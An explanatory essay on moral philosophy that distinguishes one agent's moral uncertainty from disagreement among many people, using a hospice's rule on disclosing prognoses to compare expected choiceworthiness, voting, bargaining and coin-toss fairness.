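# Moral uncertainty in one agent and the aggregation of many people's values

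## One uncertain mind and many disagreeing people

Moral uncertainty is one agent's uncertainty about which moral view is correct. Moral disagreement occurs when people hold different moral views, and each of them may be fully confident. In both cases, somebody has to act before anybody has settled the ethical question. Individuals face this problem, and so do hospital boards, legislatures and companies that must decide which values an AI system will act on.

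MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the one-person case with Alice, who has £20. She could eat out, or she could pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and she could not find out by learning more about malaria. The book's other opening example is a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members know that the tax would cost people now and benefit people later, but not how to weigh present people against future ones. MacAskill and colleagues count this as moral uncertainty too, but that treats the government as though it had one mind. In a real cabinet, some ministers might be sure that future people count fully, others might be just as sure that they count for less, and hardly any might be uncertain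 in the way Alice is. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, apply theories of moral uncertainty to the state but concede that it is unclear whose beliefs one should use.

Credence is an agent's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 0.7 in utilitarianism thinks it is probably correct and divides the remaining 0.3 among rival views. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given moral view. Some views only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as an example. On this reading, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask whether the gap between murder and lying is bigger than the gap between lying and failing to help. Other views allow choiceworthiness to be measured numerically, so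 one option can be slightly better than a second and far better than a third.

For groups, the corresponding field is social choice theory, the study of rules that turn many people's rankings or utilities into one collective ranking or choice. Its inputs usually come from people, who, unlike beliefs, have standing, meaning they are entitled to have their views or interests counted.

The literature on groups is much larger than the literature on a single uncertain agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Condorcet and Borda pioneered it in eighteenth-century France, and it took off in the twentieth century with Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. In a 1951 book, Arrow asked which procedures could turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking while meeting a few modest-looking conditions, such as respecting unanimity and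 having no dictator. With three or more options, no procedure meets them all. In a 1970 book, Sen let the procedures use numbers as well as rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he found that numbers remove the impossibility only if they are also comparable from one person to another. Work on the uncertain agent is older. In the seventeenth century, Jansenist theologians held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits would allow an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. MacAskill and colleagues identify Lockhart's *Another Moral Standard* (1977), five pages in the journal *Mind*, as the first modern article. Sustained attention came only after Lockhart's book *Moral uncertainty and its consequences* (2000), which used abortion, medical confidentiality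 and obligations to the poor as test cases.

Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty poses a distinct problem for an agent. On their view, what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about ordinary facts, not on her beliefs about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* sets out three arguments for this position. Brian Weatherson objects that an agent who consults her own moral credences cares about rightness as such, when she should care about the people and things that matter. Elizabeth Harman argues that ignorance of basic morality is no excuse, but would be one if moral beliefs determined what a person ought to do. Brian Hedden argues that any rule for acting under moral uncertainty would have to compare how much is at stake on rival moral views, and that nobody can make such comparisons.

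MacAskill and colleagues argue against them with the example of Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy equally. Jane thinks it most likely that animal welfare has no moral value, but she also finds the opposite view plausible. The risotto is better on one view she takes seriously and worse on neither, so it is hard to believe that nothing counts against her ordering the foie gras. The example shows that moral beliefs matter when one view ranks the options equally, but it leaves open what to do when the two views favor different options.

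Political philosophy has a parallel denial, which Barrett and Schmidt call the first-order moral approach. Its adherents look for the correct moral theory and apply it to the law. They treat other people's dissent only as a fact about the world. A utilitarian legislator, for example, asks which laws do the most good given that many citizens are not utilitarians. Public reason liberals reply that a government may enforce a law only if it can justify that law to every reasonable person. Both denials may be correct, but neither gives an unsure director or a divided committee much guidance.

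### Three conditions inside one mind

People often say that part of them thinks one thing and part thinks another. This can describe at least three conditions, only one of which is uncertainty about which moral view is right.

Someone who is uncertain in that strict sense thinks there is a correct answer but does not know what it is. The weights they give the competing views are credences, which a good argument can shift. MacAskill and colleagues think most people should be uncertain in this way more often than they are, because ethics is difficult, thoughtful and well-informed people disagree about it, and people are generally overconfident. In the psychological studies they cite, subjects who claimed to be 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. These findings apply to ethics only by analogy, since nobody can check moral beliefs against a set of known answers, but the analogy is reasonable.

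A value pluralist can feel the same pull in two directions as a morally uncertain person, without any moral uncertainty. Value pluralism is the view that several distinct values matter and that no single value underlies them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) gives W. D. Ross as a standard case. Ross held that there are several prima facie duties, each of which counts but can be outweighed by others, and that no common principle underlies them. Pluralists cite regret as evidence for their view. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that a person can choose correctly and still reasonably regret the option she rejected, because what she gave up was different in kind from what she gained. Her regret would be odd if she had simply chosen more of a good thing over less of it.

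The 2020 forum post *Value uncertainty* describes the mistake that follows from confusing the two conditions. Dana, who values both maximizing welfare and absolutely respecting people's rights, may try to discover which of these she "really" values. She can put weights on the two values, and the post suggests that she could even use the methods philosophers have designed for moral uncertainty. But her weights would express how important each value is to her rather than probabilities, and she should not expect further evidence to drive one of them to zero.

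In a messier case, a person has clashing intuitions and no settled view about which is correct or how much each matters. Another forum post, *Three kinds of moral uncertainty*, calls this "intrinsic" uncertainty and describes it as a power struggle between parts of the mind, as when loyalty to a friend conflicts with the common good. A commenter doubted that this was uncertainty and proposed calling it "not finished computing", because models of decision-making in the brain always reach a choice eventually. The post's author replied that they worked on preventing human extinction while also having strong intuitions that the end of life would at least end suffering, and that acting on one side had not weakened the other. A choice does get made, but the person may still have no belief about which side was right. If someone in this state reports a credence of 0.6, the number may reflect little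 more than their mood at the time.

### A hospice and its rule

A hospice needs a rule for when a patient asks about their prognosis but the family has asked the staff to keep silent. It is considering three options. Under option A, staff tell the patient everything. Under option B, they answer the patient's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing more. Under option C, they follow the family's wishes. Two moral views bear on the choice, one centred on truthfulness and the other on the family's care for its dying member. The options' choiceworthiness scores under each view are as follows.

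| | A: tell everything | B: tell what the patient asks | C: follow the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 (truthfulness) | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| View 2 (family care) | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The scores are invented, but the conflict is real. In Britain, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, tells them in *Decision making and consent* not to withhold information that a patient needs for a decision merely because someone close to the patient asks them to. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, which concerns an aggressive brain cancer, recommends something close to option B: doctors should explain to the family that they will not lie, and should ask patients whether they want to hear the news themselves or have relatives receive it for them.

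Elsewhere, clinicians tend to tell the family more than the patient. *Ethical Dilemmas Among Oncology Nurses in China*, a survey of 373 nurses, found that 43.7% reported giving the full prognosis to families and only 20.1% to patients. Another 21.5% reported giving both sides partial information, so intermediate rules like B are used in practice. *Disclosure of true medical information*, an interview study from Bangladesh, gives the reasoning behind view 2. Families said they carry the responsibility for the patient and wanted elderly relatives to die peacefully. Physicians often went along, trusting the family to judge how much the patient could bear. Even if this reasoning is mistaken, it is moral reasoning about the patient's good, not just a wish to avoid an awkward conversation.

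Suppose the hospice may legally adopt any of the three rules, and everyone agrees about the facts, including how patients and families will react to each rule. Suppose also that the scores are comparable, so a point on view 1 represents as much as a point on view 2. This last assumption is a strong one, and many philosophers reject it.

### Two readings of the same numbers

On one reading, a single director makes the hospice's decisions. She thinks one of the two views is correct but does not know which. Her credence is 0.6 in view 1 and 0.4 in view 2.

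On the other reading, 100 staff members make the decision. Sixty are sure of view 1 and forty are sure of view 2.

Weighting the two views' scores by 0.6 and 0.4 and adding them gives 6 for option A, 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6 for option B, and 4 for option C. Averaging the scores of the 100 staff gives the same three figures. The match reflects a general correspondence. MacAskill and colleagues lay it out item by item: moral theories take the place of individuals in social choice theory, and choiceworthiness takes the place of utility. They weight each theory's "vote" by the agent's credence in it because theories, unlike people, do not all count equally, and this makes the result formally a weighted voting system. Other rules also apply to both cases, and some choose A in both because view 1 has the greater weight.

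So the arithmetic is the same for the director and the staff, but the figure of 7.6 describes different things. For the director, it is an expectation. She believes that the choiceworthiness of option B is really either 8 or 7, with a 60% chance that it is 8, and 7.6 is her best estimate given what she knows. Nobody on the staff estimates 7.6. Sixty people put B at 8, forty put it at 7, and all of them would say that averaging the two figures mixes the truth with a mistake. If the staff should go by the average anyway, the reason must be something other than accuracy. Perhaps each of them has standing to shape the rules they will have to carry out, and averaging respects that. This is an argument about fairness, and it doesn't apply when the director is deciding by herself.

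Option B also plays a different role in each case. The director knows that B is not the best option, because each view ranks another option above it. Choosing it can still be sensible, as a well-known case from the philosopher Frank Jackson shows. A doctor has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version sets the partial relief at 90, the cure at 100 and death at −100. Drugs B and C then each have an expected value of 0, so the doctor should give drug A, even though she knows it is only second best. The hospice director who picks option B is hedging in the same way. She gives up 2 points if view 1 is correct and 3 if view 2 is, but avoids any chance of a zero.

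None of the staff thinks they might be wrong, so for them B is a compromise rather than a hedge, and people can object to a compromise. The sixty can say that they are the majority and that a vote would have given them A. If a vote does give them A, the forty can complain that a bare majority has made them act against their consciences at the bedside. If the director chooses A despite her 0.4 credence in view 2, she may have reason to worry that she has chosen badly, but there is no outvoted person with a grievance.

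The philosopher Susan Hurley made a related objection to treating a person's moral values as voters. Arrow's framework requires a procedure to handle any rankings people might have, but Hurley argued that a moral value can rank a given set of options in only one way. The same seems true of complete moral views. Someone who comes to rank C above A has abandoned view 1 rather than altered it, whereas any of the hundred staff could make that change and still be on the staff, with a say in the decision.

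Option B may still be right on both readings, for separate reasons. Real cases also don't divide so neatly into uncertainty and disagreement. A director with a divided staff may treat the division as evidence about which view is right. MacAskill and colleagues think she should if both sides have thought about the question as carefully as she has. The staff could reason the same way about one another. If they all did, and all arrived at credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the hospice would have a hundred uncertain people who no longer disagreed.

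## How to tell which problem you have

People who assign weights to values rarely say what the weights mean. Suppose a working group at the hospice tells the trustees that its position is "60% truthfulness, 40% family care". The group could be reporting a doubt that all its members share, a head count, or a settled judgement that both values matter and that truthfulness matters 1.5 times as much as family care. A few questions are usually enough to find out which, and the trustees should ask them before doing any arithmetic, because a shared doubt calls for more thought, while a head count calls for a fair procedure.

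### What if someone refuted one of the views?

Suppose a philosopher produces a decisive argument against view 2. Everyone at the hospice already agrees about the facts, so it has to be a moral argument. Perhaps it shows that caring for an adult can never include deciding what she may know about her own death.

The director's credence in view 2 should then fall from 0.4 towards zero. If it falls to 0.05, the weighted scores become 9.5 for option A, 7.95 for B and 0.5 for C, so she should have staff tell patients everything. She could be less confident and still reach this conclusion. With credence *p* in view 1, A scores 10*p* and B scores 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*, so A overtakes B once *p* passes 7/9, about 0.78. She would be making a mistake if she kept giving view 2 a weight of 0.4 after seeing it refuted.

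In the other version of the case, the forty staff members who hold view 2 may read the argument and reject it. They still work at the hospice, so the average for B is still 7.6. If the argument converts thirty of them, the weights will shift, but a bad argument from a popular consultant could shift them just as far. Staff turnover could also shift them without anyone learning anything about ethics. If twenty-five of the forty took jobs elsewhere, the split would be 60 to 15, and A would lead B by 8 to 7.8.

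This test concerns how a good argument should affect the weights, even if it doesn't always affect them that way. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish how certain a person is from how easily she would change her mind. Someone who swings between strong moral opinions depending on which newspaper she reads is very certain each time. Someone who doubts that insects have rights may read much more and keep the same low credence, but hold it more firmly. So a stubborn director whose weight stays at 0.4 whatever arguments she hears is reasoning badly, but her problem is still moral uncertainty rather than the aggregation of many people's values.

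People can also fake doubt. *Value uncertainty* describes Eric, who is sure of his values but pretends to be undecided because he thinks this will make other people easier to persuade. A director who says she is torn but takes no interest in arguments on either side may also be pretending, in order to persuade her staff.

It also helps to ask how much the decision-maker would value knowing the answer. If the director could learn which view is correct, she would choose A or C accordingly and score 10 either way, instead of the 7.6 she can expect from B. Knowing is worth up to 2.4 points to her, which is a reason to read, consult an ethicist or put off the decision. The staff wouldn't value the same information for themselves, because each of them thinks they already have it, though they might want the other side to learn it.

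### Who could complain?

Some patients and relatives will object whatever the hospice decides, whether a lone director or a committee makes the decision. Their complaint is about what the rule does to them, and views 1 and 2 are already about what the hospice owes them. The complaint that distinguishes moral disagreement from moral uncertainty is "my view counted for too little", which only a person can make.

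A long-running argument about utilitarianism helps explain why this matters. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and she has no complaint because she is also the one who benefits. Utilitarians reason similarly about a whole society, holding that it can be right to impose a loss on some people if that spares others a greater one. In 1971 John Rawls objected that this extends to society a principle of choice that suits a single person. He argued that utilitarians do this by imagining an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own and looks for the arrangement that satisfies them most in total, which fuses many people into one. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, quotes his conclusion: "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

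Robert Nozick also used the example of the dentist, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A dieter makes sacrifices for their own good, but Nozick argued that society can't do the same because it isn't a single being. It consists of different people, each with one life, and a person whom others sacrifice gets nothing back that makes up for it. He drew the strong conclusion that no gain to other people can justify sacrificing someone, and that this is why morality forbids aggression even when it would do more good than harm.

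A passage in *Reading Nozick* (1981), a collection of essays on the book, rejects this reasoning. It argues that weighing one person's interests against another's doesn't require "the silly idea of a social entity", only the belief, which most people hold, that it is better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one. This is a good reply to Nozick, but it doesn't answer Rawls's narrower objection, which was to arriving at utilitarianism by applying to a society reasoning that suits a single person. Rawls accepted that, for all he had shown at that stage, people choosing principles for their society on fair terms might choose utilitarian ones. They would then have a reason suited to a society.

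The trustees face the same issue if they want to use the average, since an argument that works for the director may not work for the staff. Overruling a view also has different consequences in the two cases. If the director chooses A and view 2 is false, nothing of value is lost, even though A is 10 points worse than C according to view 2. If the staff vote for A, the forty must act against their consciences, which is bad for them even if they are mistaken.

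### Can a theory be owed anything?

Rawls warned against treating many people as one, and it might also be a mistake to treat one person's doubts as though they were separate people, each with a claim. Writers on moral uncertainty often use language that suggests treating doubts this way. Lockhart called one of his proposals the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, and MacAskill wrote in 2016 that the uncertain agent's problem is to find the best compromise between competing theories.

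Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant take the idea further in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025). In their main example, Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between two moral theories, one favouring deworming pills for distant children and the other soup kitchens near her home. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. In their model, each theory has a representative who owns a share of Jane's resources and can trade with the other. They describe each representative as "initially entitled" to that share.

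Taken literally, this would be the converse of the error Rawls described. The children and the hungry neighbours may have claims on Jane, but if so, the correct theory already accounts for those claims. Jane's credence in a theory that favours the children does not give them an extra claim. The theory has no claim either, since it cannot be deprived of anything.

Kaczmarek and colleagues have other reasons for their model, though. They report that many people share their intuition about Jane, and that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. The model also avoids comparing how much is at stake on different theories, which many philosophers think is impossible. These are reasons for one person to use bargaining as a method of calculation, even if that person owes nothing to the theories.

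They also reject proportional division where it would be disastrous. In one case, ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mine shaft and twenty canaries in another. Someone torn between two views about the moral status of animals could divide the available bricks between the shafts, but this would kill all the animals. The imaginary representatives of the two views would therefore agree on something better. Two human owners of the bricks would need to reach such an agreement, but a single agent can just do the better thing. So someone can make the converse error by offering fairness to theories as a reason, but not merely by borrowing a formula from bargaining theory.

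A theory of bargaining has to specify what happens if the parties fail to agree, because whoever has less to lose from failure can hold out for more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that there is usually a fact about this when the parties are people, but no obvious one when they are theories. If the hospice staff cannot agree on a rule, perhaps each nurse will go on doing what she thinks best for her own patients, and anyone content with that can hold out. With theories, the talk of bargaining is "only metaphorical", so whoever builds the model has to choose a fallback. To tell which problem they have, the trustees could ask the working group what will happen if the two sides don't reach agreement. If the group is reporting a doubt that all its members share, the question will make little sense to them.

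### Is there a fairness reason to toss a coin?

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. He assumed that individuals and society both rank risky prospects by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Peter Diamond replied with a counterexample in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), and *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) restates it.

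Suppose a government has one indivisible good and two identical people who could receive it. It can give the good to the first person or toss a coin. If the two people count equally, the outcome has the same value, *v*, whoever gets the good. On Harsanyi's assumptions, the coin toss is worth ½*v* + ½*v* = *v*, so it is no better than giving the good to the first person. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both people a chance. Epstein and Segal accommodate this judgement by changing the formula for social welfare. A simple formula of the kind they allow multiplies the two people's expected utilities. If receiving the good has utility 1 and missing out has utility 0, giving it to the first person scores 1 × 0 = 0, while the toss scores ½ × ½ = ¼.

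Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, use the example of a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Judging a lottery to be better here violates a principle they call State Dominance, which implies that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the uncertainty turns out. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, one patient gets the kidney and the other does not, just as without a lottery. The philosopher John Broome replied that the outcomes are not the same, because getting a kidney through a fair procedure differs from getting it through an unfair one. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but say it does not settle how to redescribe the outcomes. Harsanyi rejected Diamond's example, arguing in 1975 that giving artificial randomization a moral role would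 lead to highly counterintuitive policies.

Even if Diamond was right about people, his argument does not carry over to theories. Suppose the hospice no longer has option B, the staff are split fifty-fifty, and the director has credence 0.5 in each view. A and C then both score 5. Neither side of the staff has a better claim to set the rule, and a coin toss would give each the same chance. The director could also toss a coin, but only to end the indecision, because the toss would give nobody a chance they would otherwise have lacked. The assumption that Epstein and Segal add to favour randomization gives the same result. It applies only when two individuals have opposite preferences between the two options, which cannot happen in a society of one.

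Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine a bargaining model in which moral theories play the part of the individuals. In one example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she divides her credence equally between a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. Under the model, she should flip a fair coin if she treats this as a separate decision. In another, James is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare deserves his charitable budget, and he feels drawn to splitting it. Under the model, tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole budget is as good as splitting it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the coin, and they tentatively conclude that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is the better approach.

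The coin test has limits even for groups, because a committee that tossed a coin over whether to kill someone would not look much better than Jenny. The patients who need a kidney each want something for themselves, but the hospice staff disagree about what is right, so a nurse who thinks option C betrays patients could see a coin toss as a 50% chance of betrayal. Fairness gives her a reason to share authority with her colleagues, but other reasons can outweigh it. A good compromise can also make the coin pointless. If option B is available again, all hundred staff would prefer it to a fair toss between A and C, because the toss has an expected score of 5 on each view, while B scores 8 on view 1 and 7 on view 2. The trustees should therefore ask whether refusing to toss a coin could be unfair to anyone, not whether tossing one would be the best policy.

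### An unsure director with a divided staff

Both problems can arise in the same institution. Suppose the director has credence 0.9 in view 1, while the staff are still split sixty to forty in its favour. Her credences give scores of 9 for A, 7.9 for B and 1 for C, so she would choose A. The staff's average still favours B, at 7.6. Averaging 0.9 and 0.6 would give 0.75, which is neither her confidence in view 1 nor the share of staff who hold it.

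She first has to ask whose decision it is. She can use the tests to learn that she has two problems, but not which one the trustees hired her to solve. If they have asked for her own judgement, the staff's views matter to her credences as evidence, and perhaps also as a practical constraint on which rules will work. If they have asked her to decide on the staff's behalf, her 0.9 is just one more staff member's opinion.

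### If there is one moral truth

The tests so far are based on the assumption that a moral view can be correct. Moral realists hold a strong form of this assumption, that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's opinion. If they are right, the sixty and the forty disagree partly about the director's own question, and at least one group is wrong. A good argument against view 2 should then make all of them less confident in it.

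The complaint test can still matter if realism is true. Even if view 1 is correct, the hospice may owe the forty more than an explanation of their mistake, because one of the moral truths may be that people who must carry out a rule should have a say in it, even when they are wrong about what it should be. The staff would then need to investigate together what the rule should be and settle separately who decides until they have an answer.

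### If moral truth differs between people

According to moral relativists, what is morally true for one person may not be true for another. If a nurse among the forty says the hospice should follow the family and a colleague says the opposite, both may be right by their own values. Each can be uncertain only about their own values.

Values can still be uncertain in several ways. *Value uncertainty* points out that behaviour is an unreliable guide to values. For example, Garry Kasparov's loss to the chess computer Deep Blue does not show that he valued losing. People can also be unsure what they will value in future, or what they would value after ideal reflection or if they knew more. Someone who cares nothing for octopuses might start to care after learning about their nervous systems.

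If relativism is true, the director's 0.6 might be her credence that she would put truthfulness first after reflection. An argument against view 2 or a week on the wards could still change that credence if it revealed something about what she cares about. The staff can also learn from an argument what their own values imply, but no argument can establish that the forty are wrong to have different values from the sixty. The director's problem and the staff's problem are therefore less alike under relativism than under realism.

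Not everyone who thinks morality depends on minds is a relativist. As *Value uncertainty* notes, moral truth could depend on the judgement of an ideal observer and still be the same for everyone. The staff would then be disagreeing about what this observer would approve of, and at least one side would again be wrong. So the refutation test depends on whether there is one answer for everybody, not on whether that answer depends on minds.

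### Doubt that nothing could settle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment, argued that moral uncertainty functions as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it, a condition that resembles the refutation test. He was describing an artificial agent with an uncertain utility function, meaning that how much it values an outcome depends on facts it does not know. In his deliberately silly example, an agent assigns eating cake a utility of 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald, so it has a motive to study history. If its values depended instead on a quantum coin tossed inside a sealed box that explosives then destroyed, and it could never find out how the coin landed, it would behave from then on as if it had a single, fixed utility function.

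In the hospice example, if nothing could ever change the director's credences, she would always score each option by adding 0.6 times its value on view 1 to 0.4 times its value on view 2. A value pluralist who was certain that truthfulness and family care matter in those proportions would make the same choices, so nobody could tell the two apart by their choices alone.

This is correct as a claim about behaviour, at least for agents who maximize a weighted average, but it is harder to accept as a claim about what uncertainty is. The coin in the box landed one way or the other, and anyone who hears the story is unsure which. Similarly, the director thinks that one of the two views is wrong and that B is not the best option, while the pluralist thinks B is best. An engineer could ignore this difference, but it matters to someone trying to understand her own mind.

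"Observation" in this condition also has to be read broadly enough to include hearing an argument or reflecting on a case. No instrument can detect whether truthfulness matters more than a family's care, so on a narrower reading very little human doubt about ethics would count as moral uncertainty.

### If moral judgements are not beliefs

Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements are desires, or something like them, rather than beliefs. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this makes moral uncertainty surprisingly hard to explain. They credit the problem to a 2002 paper by Michael Smith, though Lars Bergström raised it in a Swedish textbook in 1990.

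A moral judgement can vary both in how certain a person is that something matters and in how much they think it matters. A desire seems to vary only in strength. One director might be 40% confident that family wishes matter to degree 10, while another is certain that they matter to degree 4. If each has a single desire to respect those wishes, both desires might have a strength of 4, even though only the first director is morally uncertain.

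Non-cognitivists have tried several ways to distinguish how much someone thinks a thing matters from how certain they are that it does. One uses second-order desires. The strength of Mary's desire to keep her promises would represent how much she thinks promises matter, and the strength of her desire to have that desire would represent her certainty. But suppose a demon threatens to harm her family unless she wants to keep her promises. She would then have a very strong desire to want to keep them, without being any more certain that promises matter.

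James Lenman proposed that someone who wonders whether an act is wrong is wondering whether an improved version of herself would disapprove of it. This gives her a real belief to be uncertain about. In a 2009 paper, Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson objected that this belief is about the wrong thing. To avoid circularity, Lenman has to describe the improved self in non-moral terms, for example as clever and fully informed. The director could be certain that such a version of herself would choose A and still wonder whether A is right.

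Michael Ridge tried to account for this further doubt. On his account, a person's moral certainty also depends on how strongly she wants to do what such an adviser would approve of, relative to her other desires. Bykvist and Olson replied that falling in love would then make people less certain about morality, because a strong new desire makes their other desires relatively weaker. Ridge could avoid this by using the absolute strength of the desire, but depression weakens desires in general, and a depressed person can be as sure as ever that cruelty is wrong.

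In 2012 Andrew Sepielli offered a more elaborate account, which builds on Mark Schroeder's idea of an attitude called "being for". To think murder wrong is to be for blaming people for murder. The strength of this attitude represents a person's certainty, and the amount of blame she is for represents how wrong she thinks the act is. Someone who is sure that tax evasion is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming people mildly for it. This separates certainty from degree of wrongness, but MacAskill and colleagues think that several of the earlier problems return. Depression could still weaken the attitude without weakening the conviction. A utilitarian could be certain that murder is wrong but oppose blaming murderers because she thinks blame does more harm than good. They also doubt that anyone could compare such an attitude with an ordinary belief, although people can easily say that they are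 more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than that utilitarianism is true.

They conclude that non-cognitivists may yet find an answer. They do not take the failures as proof that moral uncertainty does not exist, since it seems obvious that people experience it. They are right, because the experience is better established than any of these theories.

Moral disagreement poses no such difficulty for non-cognitivists, because desires can conflict as easily as beliefs can. If sixty people want staff to tell patients the truth and forty want staff to follow the family's wishes, their desires conflict.

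### Does the distinction collapse without moral facts?

A sceptic could go further and argue that, without moral facts, there is nothing for the director to be uncertain about or for the staff to get wrong. Both cases would then be a matter of combining conflicting, weighted preferences, and would differ only in whether those preferences belong to one person or several.

The sceptic is partly right. If the simplest form of non-cognitivism is true, uncertainty is hard to distinguish from value conflict within a single mind, because the director who thought she was uncertain may really be in the pluralist's position, pulled by two desires of different strengths. But we can still distinguish one mind from many, because the complaint and coin tests never relied on moral facts about truthfulness or family care. Forty members of staff can object that nobody listened to them, which the weaker of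 the director's two desires cannot do.

The sceptic can reply that if there are no moral facts, it is not a fact that anyone ought to listen to the forty. The force of this reply depends on the kind of scepticism. If the values of everyone at the hospice support people's claims to a hearing, a relativist can say that the claims are valid by those values. A non-cognitivist can endorse the claims as sincerely as anyone else, and can act on them without regarding them as facts. Only an error theorist, who thinks that all moral claims are false, has to deny that the forty have any moral claim to be heard. But she must also deny that the hospice has any moral reason to tell patients the truth, so her view is no argument for treating the staff like the contents of one person's mind. She may still recognize non-moral reasons to listen to the forty. The hospice may have promised its staff a vote,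 and if it ignores the forty, they may resign or keep following families' wishes when nobody is checking.

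## Setting the weights

The director and the staff both give view 1 a weight of 0.6, but the director gets that number by thinking about ethics, while the staff get it by deciding who has a say and then counting.

### What should move a credence

Only evidence should change a credence. In ethics, evidence includes arguments, intuitions about cases and the judgement of other thoughtful people. The director should not raise her credence in view 2 because families would be pleased, or because its supporters have lost the last three votes. If exactly one view is correct, her credences must sum to 1. If she starts to take seriously a third view, on which doctors should decide what is good for each patient to hear, any credence she gives it must come out of the 0.6 and 0.4 she gave the first two. If she finds the third view absurd, she can give it a credence of 0.001 and mostly ignore it.

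MacAskill and colleagues do not assume that people have precise credences, and the hospice director does not need one. As before, A beats B only when her credence in view 1 is above about 0.78. A similar calculation shows that B beats C when it is above 3/11, or about 0.27. If she is sure only that her credence lies between 0.3 and 0.75, she can still choose B.

MacAskill and colleagues also leave open whether a person should use the credences she has or the ones she ought to have, given her evidence. If the director's 0.6 came from a grudge against interfering relatives, she should act on it anyway under the first reading, but correct it before acting under the second.

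### Who has standing

Standing belongs to people, and by default each person has the same amount. A nurse who holds the view the director finds absurd still has one vote in a hundred, even if she is wrong. If being wrong reduced her vote, the staff would have to settle the ethical question before they could decide how much each vote counts, and then they would have no need to vote.

Some philosophers reject equal votes in favour of epistocracy, in which a small group of competent people decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes two replies based on fairness. The first is that everyone has a right to an equal opportunity for influence, so excluding people would be unfair even if they were proven incompetent. The second comes from David Estlund, who accepts that some people judge better than others but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable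 doubt, so the people left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. Only Estlund's reply depends on the lack of a good test of competence.

Giving everyone equal weight doesn't settle who should be included. So far only the hospice's staff have voted, though the rule will affect patients and relatives more than anyone. Suppose the trustees add 60 patients and relatives to the vote, of whom 45 hold view 2. The majority then shifts to view 2, by 85 votes to 75. Changing who votes would not by itself give the director a reason to reverse her own opinion, although she might learn something from what the new voters think.

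Some of those affected cannot vote. An unconscious patient has interests but no current opinion about disclosure, and the same is true of animals and future generations when a government makes laws. Standing can therefore mean that others must count a person's interests rather than her view, which requires someone to speak for those interests.

There are also arguments for giving some people more weight than others. Barrett and Schmidt think a government should give some weight to outsiders' objections but more to those of its own members. Members know local conditions better, and they are the ones the government coerces. Arguments from community and stability also apply more strongly within a society. Nearly every reason for justifying laws to people applies to members, but only some apply to outsiders. Similar arguments could give the nurses who must carry out the hospice's rule a bigger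 say than the accountants. But the trustees should know which argument they are relying on. If nurses get extra votes because they know more about dying patients, rather than because they have to live with the rule, they should lose those votes if the chaplains turn out to know more.

### Whose credences should a government use?

Barrett and Schmidt describe three ways to decide whose credences a government should use.

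The first is to address a particular person. Someone who is unsure about morality can ask what the government should do given her own credences, and a philosopher can then do the same for the next person, whose credences differ. Each citizen gets an answer, but different citizens may get different answers.

The second approach is to ask which credences would be rational. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that a high credence in a deeply racist view may be irrational, while a wide range of credences in views such as libertarianism and consequentialism may be rational. An argument that works across the whole range does not depend on anyone's actual opinions. They call this approach arguably the most "philosophical" of the three. But it will often fail to settle close cases, because different credences within the range will support different laws.

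The third approach is to treat the society itself as having credences, using the distribution of beliefs in the population in place of one person's probabilities. This requires deciding whose beliefs to include (everyone's, only those of reasonable people, or only those of the decision-makers) and how to combine them. Barrett and Schmidt set these questions aside and stay neutral between the three approaches.

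### Laws that everyone can live with

Barrett and Schmidt mainly ask whether moral uncertainty supports public justification, the public reason liberals' requirement that laws be justifiable to every reasonable person. They find an early version of the argument that it does in John Rawls and Gerald Gaus. On this argument, if at least one reasonable person is right about each law, then a law that no reasonable person rejects is safe to enforce. Barrett and Schmidt object that this covers only the risk of enforcing a bad law. It leaves out the risk of failing to enforce a good one, and how bad each mistake would be.

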